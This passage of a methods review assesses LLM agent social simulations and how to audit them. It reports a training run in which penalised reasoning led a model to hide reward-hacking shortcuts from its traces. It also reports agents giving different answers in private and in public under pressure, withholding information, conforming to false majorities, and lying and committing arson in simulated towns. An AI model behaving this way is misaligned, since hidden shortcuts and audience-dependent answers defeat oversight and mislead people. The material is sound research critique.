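Training models to match people's actual answers can also help. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model wrote a short argument and then an answer, and was rewarded when the answer matched that person's or party's own. The training algorithm was the one DeepSeek used for R1.

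The table shows scores on new questions before and after this reward training. The measure, macro-F1, gives each answer option equal weight. Random guessing scores 50 on the Swiss questions and 33 on the others.

| Model | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 66.9 | 49.0 → 52.5 | 42.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 49.4 | 35.1 → 38.4 |
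| Magistral 24B | 67.6 → 70.7 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

Scores rose in eight of nine cases. Qwen3 and Magistral had already learned to reason, but this gave them no consistent advantage, as Llama ended with higher scores than Qwen3 on all three datasets. Neutral answers were the hardest to predict, and the models generally represented right-wing positions less well than left-wing ones.

The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the reward, although the paper's title credits reasoning. No model received the same reward training without writing an argument, and the examples used for the earlier fine-tuning apparently contained written arguments too. Other work provides evidence that the training target matters. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded predictions for being close to the proportions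 of people who chose each gamble, and prediction errors on new problems fell. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, was better at predicting people's behavior on tasks outside its training.

### Choosing a setup to simulate people

Researchers should choose the reasoning setup that best reproduces human data on the outcome they want to predict. For a negotiation, this means checking how often talks succeed, not only how varied or reasonable the individual moves look. A model's success at mathematics or strategy is no evidence that it reproduces human behavior.

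When no human data exist, researchers can only make an informed guess about whether reasoning will help. It is more likely to help where people come close to the best answer, as in weighing evidence about the buttons, and more likely to hurt where they reliably depart from it, as in making risky choices or conforming to an obviously wrong majority. People also contributed more than any of the reasoning models did in public goods games with punishment. If the evidence doesn't favor either option, running the simulation under two setups shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

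For decisions with a few options, the researcher could instead have the model forecast what percentage of people would choose each option, and let the program draw each agent's action from those percentages. This restores the spread of choices in a single round, but not the lasting differences between people. Suppose 30% of people always refuse an offer and the rest always accept. After three rounds, 70% of people have never refused. If every agent instead has a 30% chance of refusing each time, only about 34% (0.7³) have never refused. The expected refusal rate in each round is the same in both cases, but the agents have different histories to react to.

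Agents often lack such lasting differences. In the pilot by Downes and colleagues, 92% to 100% of the agents on each model followed the same conditional strategy, and none was a free-rider. In human experiments of this type, about 30% of people are free-riders. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a different game and the agents faced no real dilemma. Adding personas may not be enough. In tests by Binz and colleagues, details such as age, education and nationality hardly improved predictions of individuals' responses.

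A simulation can match people's behavior for the wrong reasons. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 people in India to rate three sunscreen products and explain their ratings. People's own reasons helped predict whether they intended to buy. The reasons that models generated for them sounded plausible but often just repeated the product description. A simulation with this flaw might predict current sales correctly and still mislead a company about whether to lower the price or provide better evidence of safety.

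The rule also rests on limited evidence about groups. Most of these studies tested models one at a time, and Andric's negotiations used a single protocol without human participants. For models whose reasoning can't be turned off, researchers can only choose the level of effort.

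## Finding out why agents acted as they did

Researchers have four kinds of evidence about why an agent acted as it did. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. **Explanations given afterwards.** Text that a model writes after an action can't have caused it. At best it is a good guess at the reason.
2. **Reasoning traces written before the action.** This text can influence the choice, but other influences may not appear in it.
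3. **Measurements inside the model.** These can show what information the model represents as it acts, though not whether it uses that information.
4. **Interventions.** The researcher changes one thing and compares what the agents do. This is direct evidence of a cause, provided that nothing else changed.

### Statements in public and in private

When agents come to agree, they may have changed their judgement or only their public statements. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between agents' private and public answers. Two agents discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, for five rounds. At each turn, the program asked for an off-the-record answer, which it described as confidential, and a public answer for the other agent to read. The prompts didn't tell the agents to agree with or persuade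 each other.

Without added pressure, the first agent's public and off-the-record answers took different sides in 2.8% of its turns. When the prompt gave that agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, or something to gain by agreeing, the rate rose to 39.9%, ranging from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one off-the-record answer, the agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" partly because of its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for a promotion was insufficient.

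Both requests came with the same role, background and public history, so the difference between the answers is good evidence that the expected audience changes what agents write. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the off-the-record answer is the model's real view. A model playing a junior colleague with a powerful sponsor may just write what such a person would confide.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a group opinion that doesn't exist. Four agents running on the same model chose to approve, block or request further review in each of 480 cases. They decided first alone, then again after reading comments attributed to the other agents. The comments leaned towards a wrong option without stating a vote. In one case, a bank should have reviewed a $5 million transfer through anonymous wallets, but a comment pointed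 out that the client had supplied all the required documents.

| Correct decisions | Alone | Neutral comments | Leaning comments | Stated majority for the wrong option | Others' private decisions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 75% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 81% | 58% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 73% | 29% | 26% | 77% |

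Leaning comments lowered accuracy in all nine models tested. With Qwen2.5 7B, the number of correct agents fell from at least three to at most one in 47% of cases. Neutral comments changed accuracy by less than 5 points in every model except Llama, which did slightly worse with neutral comments than with leaning ones. Llama's drop therefore can't be attributed to the direction of the comments.

The proposed explanation is that agents misjudge what the others privately think. Their estimates were wrong in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. But the comments were written by the researchers, not by the agents whose private decisions were used as the correct answers. An agent that took a comment as support for approval may have read it correctly even if its estimate was counted as wrong.

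The differences between models don't support the explanation either. Models that misjudged their peers more often tended to switch to the suggested wrong option less often (rank correlation −0.62). However, nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the relation could differ within a single model.

Revealing the private decisions restored accuracy for most models, but the same thing would happen if agents just copied those decisions. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions are also evidence about the case, and that the comments may persuade by their content. Putting the text of the comments in the case file, without attributing it to any speaker, would show how much of the effect is social.

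### Counting words and coding reasons in traces

The simplest way to analyse reasoning traces is to count words. Liu and colleagues calculated a "Paranoia Ratio" from the wording of traces and found that it rose as agents saw more history. But a longer history gives agents more past behaviour to write about, so the ratio could rise even if the wording had no effect on their choices. Counting words about cooperation has a similar problem, because an agent that is about to cooperate will usually mention cooperating.

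Other researchers have a model sort the reasons into categories. Tewolde and colleagues used 15 categories and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used 17, both with a method from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. One category covers the wish to raise everyone's combined payoff, even if the agent itself ends up with less. The coding model records whether a reason is present, not how much it mattered, so a trace in which the agent considers the group's payoff and then dismisses it could get the same code as one in which the agent acts on it. For mediation and contracts, Tewolde and colleagues coded only the final decision, so the results don't show why agents proposed or voted for a plan.

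The coder shouldn't see the action, since it could then infer the reason from the choice. People should also code a sample for comparison. Raw agreement can be misleading when a category is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each find a category in 90% of traces and agree on 90% of all traces. Chance would give 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

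### What traces leave out

Even perfect coding can't recover a reason that the trace omits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

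If the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned, and the 26% increase applies to their number, it ended with 126, 46 of them unmentioned. A researcher who relied on the traces would have counted 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, and concluded that the model had improved slightly. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

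This run was small, separate from any production model, and didn't involve social games. Still, users of a commercial model rarely know what pressures shaped its traces, so a difference between two models' traces may reflect training rather than motives. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark.

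Summaries of hidden reasoning traces can also mislead. A developer's forum post, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, reports that a question about the capital of France produced a summary containing "Seriously? That's basic geography." A researcher who counted hostile words in such summaries would not be able to tell whether the tone came from the reasoning or the summary.

### Following a decision through a trace

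With an open-weight model, researchers can test whether the text of a reasoning trace matters. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds against five kinds of scripted opponent. The model saw the previous ten rounds. After each sentence of a trace, the researchers asked which kind of opponent the model faced and what it would do, and read the probabilities of the possible answers. They also removed sentences one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the later text changed.

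The model's preferred action typically settled only after 98% of the reasoning trace, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification of an earlier decision. Its view of the opponent settled sooner, after 29% of the trace for an opponent that always defected and 88% for one playing tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last move. Changes in this view predicted later changes in the preferred action better than the reverse. This is consistent with the view influencing the action, but something else in the trace could have driven both.

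The model misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of these, it had favoured the right answer earlier in the trace and then dropped it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection and defected in return. This isn't always a reasoning error, because after ten rounds of mutual defection a tit-for-tat opponent and a constant defector have identical records.

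### Whether an agent that gives in still represents its premise

Researchers can also look for information that never appears in the text. At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers h for the current position. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, estimates which words these numbers make the model likely to write:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

J is the average effect that a small change in this layer has on the last layer, norm rescales the numbers, and W turns them into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word). In one round of a tit-for-tat game, Chaipat and colleagues found signs of "exploit" about 600 tokens before it appeared in the trace.

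*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) applied this lens to conformity. Suppose an agent has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", it has to work out that the country is Spain, although nobody writes "Spain". Three scripted peers then answer "Rome". If the agent switches to "Rome", the lens can be used to check whether it still represents Spain.

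The researchers checked whether the unstated premise ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 word pieces as the agent began its answer. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity, so a score of 0 means that the premise appeared no more often than that entity. (Agents almost never gave in on capitals. Most results come from similar questions, such as which country a person's birth city is in.)

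| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that gave in to the majority. In all four models, these agents still represented the premise when their first answer was hidden. They could therefore work out the premise again from the question while giving the majority's answer.

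An agent can represent a premise without believing the answer that follows from it. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened its representation in agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and the other two models showed no effect. Ni and Zou chose this strength after seeing the results, so the effects may be smaller in a new test.

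A low premise score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. When a coordinator told agents which answer to give, the score was close to zero in three of the models, although nobody had given the agents a reason to change their minds. The study also covers only facts each model knew, 3% to 9% of the collection, and its agents answered without written reasoning. It is unknown whether agents that reason in writing also keep a premise they no longer state.

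Hiding one line of the transcript raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Experimenters who compare reasoning setups should therefore show the agent its own earlier answers in all conditions or in none.

### Changing one part of the group

An intervention can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outcome. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten agents exchange information they needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A poor result could mean that agents didn't share, or that they failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished tasks. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time.

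| Tasks completed, as a share of perfect play | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

OpenAI's o3 agents did almost perfectly when the program shared information for them, so they could ask and submit but didn't share enough themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Agents' private thoughts before acting suggested that some withheld information deliberately, though Yadav and colleagues warn that such thoughts may justify a choice rather than cause it.

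The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. When its agents wrote their own requests, they sent about 95 truthful replies per 100 requests, so they seemed to withhold little. Automating the requests should have helped them, but their output fell by two-thirds. The program asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, which may have overwhelmed agents with requests. If so, the intervention changed the agents' workload as well as who made the requests. Limiting the program to the number of requests that agents normally send would test this.

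### A worked case: cooperation collapses

Suppose 24 agents on one model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Cooperation starts at 85% and falls to 20% by round 20. The prompt lists all past rounds, and many traces mention exploitation. At least four explanations fit:

- **Retaliation:** agents punish past defections even though they expect their partner to return cooperation.
- **Misreading:** agents take a partner who is only retaliating for one who always defects.
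- **Expected end:** agents think that the last round is near.
- **Long prompt:** the growing record distracts agents from the instruction to maximise their long-run total.

The traces can't show whether an agent was retaliating or had misread the situation, since it could mention exploitation in either case. To tell any two explanations apart, researchers can make a change that should restore cooperation if one is correct but not if the other is.

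| Explanations to separate | Change | Cooperation recovers if the cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation or misreading | Tell agents that the partner copies their last move | Misreading |
| Retaliation or expected end | Announce at least 50 more rounds | Expected end |
| Retaliation or long prompt | Replace the record with an equally long one of mutual cooperation | Retaliation |
| Misreading or expected end | Tell agents that the partner copies their last move | Misreading |
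| Misreading or long prompt | Give the same record as a one-line count | Long prompt |
| Expected end or long prompt | Announce at least 50 more rounds | Expected end |

Liu and colleagues replaced the record, and in their fine-tuning experiment they changed the model instead of the prompt.

To make these comparisons, the researcher saves each run at round 20 and continues it in two copies, one with the change and one without. If the change adds a sentence, the other copy needs neutral padding, as in the matched design above. What agents are told should also be true, so if the prompt says that the partner repeats the agent's last move, a program that does this has to replace the partner in both copies.

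Several causes may act together. If a record of mutual cooperation brings the cooperation rate back to only 60%, a further copy that also announces 50 more rounds would show whether part of the remaining gap arises because the agents expect the game to end soon.

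## Checking whether a result holds outside the run that produced it

Changing one thing in a saved run can show why cooperation collapsed in that run. It can't show that cooperation would collapse again with new random choices, a reworded prompt or a different model. Researchers can check this in eight steps:

1. Repeat whole runs.
2. Reword the prompts and relabel the options.
3. Swap models and versions.
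4. Compare the agents with simple rule-based ones.
5. Test whether the model recognises the experiment.
6. Compare individual behaviour with data.
7. Compare group outcomes with data.
8. Predict cases that played no part in building the simulation.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. For example, a match with human data means little if the next run of the same simulation would not have matched.

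### Five towns of AI agents

The simulated towns built by the start-up Emergence AI are a good case to audit. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents into each of five towns for up to 15 days. Every town had the same rules and the same ten roles, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. Agents could vote on laws, write blog posts, send each other credits, punch, steal and set buildings on fire. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mix of all four. The crime counts below come from the company's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

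| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents passed many laws, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes kept rising until the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Agents neglected their own survival and died within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

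The totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in 4 days and Gemini's committed 683 in 15, which is about 46 a day in both towns. The counts are also uncertain. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, not 352, and the paper gives both 28 and 56 as the number of fires set by one agent.

Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), an article in *Fortune*, presented the results as a verdict on the models. But Claude's agents also told the most confirmed lies, claiming in 18 messages to have no credits when they still had some. Grok's agents did this 4 times, but they survived so briefly that their daily rate was similar.

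Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" but don't give the number. They report one "representative" run per town and say that figures varied between runs while the general character of each town stayed the same. They don't claim to rank the models.

### What one run can show

Suppose a model's town collapses in a proportion x of all runs. The chance that n runs all end in collapse is xⁿ, so the lower end of the 95% interval for x is the value at which xⁿ = 0.025. (This exact method suits very small samples better than the Wilson interval used earlier.)

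| Runs, all ending in collapse | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible collapse rate | 2.5% | 29% | 48% | 69% | 88% |

After a single collapse, the true collapse rate could be almost anything. Comparing two models on one run each is no better, because if both models' towns collapsed half the time, half of all such comparisons would still show one town surviving and the other collapsing. The consistency that Akkil and colleagues report makes a fluke less likely, but calculating how much less likely requires the number of runs and their outcomes.

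### Why ten agents are not ten observations

Agents in one town share a history, so a single early quarrel can affect everyone. On the first day in Grok's town, one agent punched another, who hit back within the same minute, and a theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. The ten deaths in that town are therefore not ten independent observations.

If an outcome has variance σ² for one agent, and any two agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ, the average of m agents has the variance

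Var(average) = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective sample size, just as a similar formula gave the effective size of a debating team. Here ρ measures how much more alike agents are within a run than across runs.

Suppose five runs of a ten-agent town end with 10, 9, 8, 2 and 1 survivors. Overall, 30 of 50 agents survive, or 60%. To estimate ρ, the researcher compares two quantities:

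- B is the variance of the five survival rates multiplied by the number of agents per run: 10 × 0.175 = 1.75.
- W is the average variance among agents within a run, which is 0.111.

ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W] = (1.75 − 0.11) / (1.75 + 1.00) = 0.60

The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.60 = 6.4, so the 50 agents carry about as much information as 8 independent ones.

| Method | 95% interval for the survival rate |
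|---|---|
| Treat all 50 agents as independent | 46% to 74% |
| Adjust for clustering | 26% to 94% |
| Use one survival rate per run | 8% to 100% |

The last method is the safest with so few runs. It treats the five survival rates as the data and uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary.

Adding agents to each run hardly increases the effective sample size. With 100 agents per run and the same ρ, it would still be about 8, whereas 50 runs of ten agents would raise it to about 79.

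A single run isn't even enough to estimate ρ. In each of the four single-model towns, all ten agents had the same outcome. The cause could be the model or the events of that particular run, and one run per model isn't enough to distinguish the two. Counts of events have the same problem. In the mixed town, two agents committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown. A lie sent to five agents is also counted five times.

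The variation between runs also determines how many are necessary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, each condition needs about

runs = 15.7 · s² / d²

where s² is the variance between run averages. With the 0.175 from the example, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 69 runs per condition, and detecting 40 points takes about 17.

Repeating long simulations takes a lot of compute. The five reported runs comprised 70,489 actions, so running every town 30 times would take about 2.1 million. Shorter runs would be a sensible compromise, since the towns already differed clearly within the first week.

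### Rewording the prompt and swapping the model

Repeating a run with the same prompt can't show whether the result depends on that prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with 30 runs per condition and the run as the unit of analysis. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout changed, from a paragraph to a bullet list or a table.

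GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

When their partner always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents with the paragraph always cooperated and agents with the table never did, to the precision reported. This follows from their scores. An agent earned 3 points in each round for cooperating with this partner and 5 for defecting, and agents with the table averaged 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph, the largest difference possible.

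Other changes mattered much less. Changing the format of the play history usually changed cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, changing how many past posts the agents remembered had no significant effect, but showing them ten posts at a time instead of five increased clustering by opinion. Ye and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so small effects like this one need confirmation, though the 76-point gap is far too large for such an adjustment to matter.

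Some changes alter the social situation itself. For example, clustering also rose when the network began with more links between like-minded agents, as one would expect in real life. Such a result narrows the conditions under which a claim holds, whereas a result that depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points suggests that the claim is about the prompt. Ye and colleagues recommend the fewest checks for exploring an idea, more for explaining a mechanism and the most for advising on policy.

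The prompt may also account for some of the violence in the simulated towns. It lists punching among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", one of its basic needs, but then warns that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description also recommends physical confrontations. An agent that punches may be following one part of the prompt over another. Removing punching from the list would show how much of the violence comes from listing it.

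The makers instead attribute the crimes to the time agents had to develop distinct personalities, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. But five of Grok's agents had already broken rules by the end of the first day, so a long run wasn't necessary in their case.

Swapping models should change only the model. The towns used cheaper models, and Grok ran in a version without reasoning, but the paper doesn't list reasoning settings for the others. Differences between towns could therefore come from the confounds between reasoning setups described earlier.

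Differences in roles can also distort a comparison between runs. Grok's agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of calmer neighbours. However, Grok filled all ten roles in the first town and only three in the second. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns over many runs.

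Emergence AI also suggests that Claude's agents can learn bad behaviour from others, because they broke rules only in the mixed town. They committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent on one day against a neighbour who had burned down its home twice. This is a single episode in a single run, and it could be retaliation rather than a learned norm.

### Comparing with agents that follow simple rules

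It may be possible to explain a group outcome without a language model. To test this, Taillandier and colleagues propose keeping the network and rules the same but replacing the agents with programs that ignore one another and choose at random, with the same overall frequencies as the language-model agents. If the programs produce the same group pattern, the original agents' conversations are not needed to explain it.

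A non-significant difference isn't enough to show that a result holds outside the run that produced it, because a study with few runs may miss a real difference. Taillandier and colleagues propose instead choosing in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then testing whether the actual difference is smaller. They have not yet tried this.

The towns could be rerun with scripted agents that recharge whenever their energy runs low and seek credits the rest of the time. This would show whether GPT-5-mini's agents died because they failed at a routine task or because the town's economy was too harsh for any simple strategy.

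A simple rule may also explain why crime levelled off in the mixed town. Programs that commit crimes at a constant rate until they die would produce a similar curve. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI's account links the change to the deaths of seven agents.

### Testing whether the model recognises the experiment

Language models are trained on text that describes famous experiments and their results. A model that conforms in Asch's line test may be responding to its peers, or it may be imitating the participants described in its training data.

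In August 2026, researchers tried to separate these explanations in three open-weight models. Five scripted peers named the wrong line before the model answered. One prompt presented this as a routine perception task, while the other told the model it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment. A second version replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

| Conformity of gpt-oss-120B | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
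|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0% | 83% |
| Invented symbols | 0% | 39% |

Two Llama models almost never conformed in any of these conditions. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it hadn't misjudged the lines.

This test shows how the model behaves when it is told the experiment's name. The model never conformed when it saw the same textbook lines without the name, so the test doesn't show that it recognises the experiment unaided. The name may also act as an instruction to behave like a typical participant. Giving the model a different experiment's name would help test this, but the researchers haven't done so.

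Results from familiar test material can also be misleading. When the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as warm and fond of harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols. A researcher who used only the textbook version with lines would have overestimated how generally this model conforms.

The prompt in the towns describes the agents as AI agents in "an agent civilization", without calling it a simulation. But the description of the arson tool refers to "your character", which may lead a model to treat arson as a move in a role-playing game. A test that placed a similar temptation in ordinary office software would better indicate how deployed agents behave.

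### Comparing with people, from individuals to new cases

For simulations of people, the remaining steps require human data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such simulations and sorted the evidence for them into five kinds:

- judgements by people or language models that the behaviour looks human
- resemblance to well-known social patterns
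- comparison with earlier simulations
- comparison with human data
- internal consistency, such as stability when settings change

Fifteen of the 35 papers in the review relied only on subjective judgement, including informal comparisons with known patterns. Most papers reported a single run, and none tested sensitivity to the settings well enough to establish reliability. The review's search ended in March 2025, so it doesn't cover most of the experiments described here.

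Larooij and Törnberg also found that researchers often check the wrong aspect of a simulation. Many social media simulations are meant to test how a ranking algorithm affects users, but the researchers check whether the posts read like real ones. To test an algorithm, it is more important to check whether simulated users reply to and share posts when real users would.

The check should start with individual behaviour because different individual rules can produce the same group outcome. Suppose 60% of people donate to a charity because they care about the cause, while 60% of agents donate because their neighbours did. The totals match, but hiding neighbours' donations would affect only the agents. Comparing how people and agents respond to their neighbours' donations would reveal the difference.

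Group outcomes need a separate check because small individual errors can build up through interaction. The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. Agents in OASIS followed earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. Where no human data exist, a two-sided plausibility screen like Andric's can only reject results that are too uniform to be believable.

The hardest test of a simulation is predicting new cases. Researchers can set aside some communities or experiments while they build the simulation, then use it to predict them. Historical events are a weaker test because the model's training data may include the outcome. The simulation of how news of the Higgs boson spread in 2012 has this problem. A better test is to predict events that occur after the training data end and record the predictions before anyone knows the results.

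### Can these simulations explain society?

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that results from simulations with language-model agents can be trusted beyond the run that produced them. In their view, social simulations have earned trust in two ways. Some researchers fit a detailed simulation closely to data, while others, like Schelling, build one so simple that its mechanism is easy to see. Language-model agents are difficult to fit to data and too opaque to count as simple. They do see one possible use for these agents, in studying how stories and shared meanings shape a society.

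Taillandier and colleagues see the most value in using language-model agents for serious games and other interactive settings that depend on believable dialogue. They also accept exploratory studies if the pattern holds under new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and other models, and if data could prove it wrong. To explain causes, they would use a language model only in particular parts of a rule-based simulation, and only if it explains more than simple rules do. They consider precise forecasts, such as election results, unsupported for now. The simulated Scottish election, which was off by about nine points in party vote shares, fits this view.

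*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* treats the known weaknesses of simulations as solvable. It supports using simulations for pilot and exploratory studies now, and more widely as models improve.

The main disagreement is about when a match with known data justifies trusting a simulation in a new situation. An optimist can argue that we can trust a simulation that has correctly predicted many unseen cases, even if nobody fully understands the model inside it. A sceptic can reply that without this understanding, nobody knows which new case the simulation will get wrong. The 76-point effect of a persona's layout supports the sceptic, at least for simulations that haven't passed tests on unseen cases.

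The objection that the models are too opaque is weaker for small games. De Marzo and colleagues summarised agents' behaviour in a simple curve and used it to predict when groups would get stuck. A group's behaviour can therefore have an understandable mechanism even when the underlying model is opaque. However, this mechanism describes AI agents and may not describe people.

### Which checks matter for which purpose

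| Check | To learn about people | To learn about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat whole runs | Essential | Essential |
| Reword and relabel | The conclusion should survive changes that people would ignore | Sensitivity to wording is itself a finding about the agents |
| Swap models | Agreement between models helps, but they may share the same errors | Necessary for claims about agents in general; repeat for each new version |
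| Simple rule-based agents | Show whether language models improve the explanation | Show whether the outcome depends on the model or the environment |
| Recognition | The model may repeat a textbook result | The model may act differently when deployed |
| Individuals, groups and new cases | Compare with human data | Compare with records of deployed agents |

A company studying its own agents can accept a result that holds for only one model and one prompt if it deploys exactly that combination. But a researcher simulating voters can't rely on such a result, because prompt formatting doesn't affect real voters' opinions.
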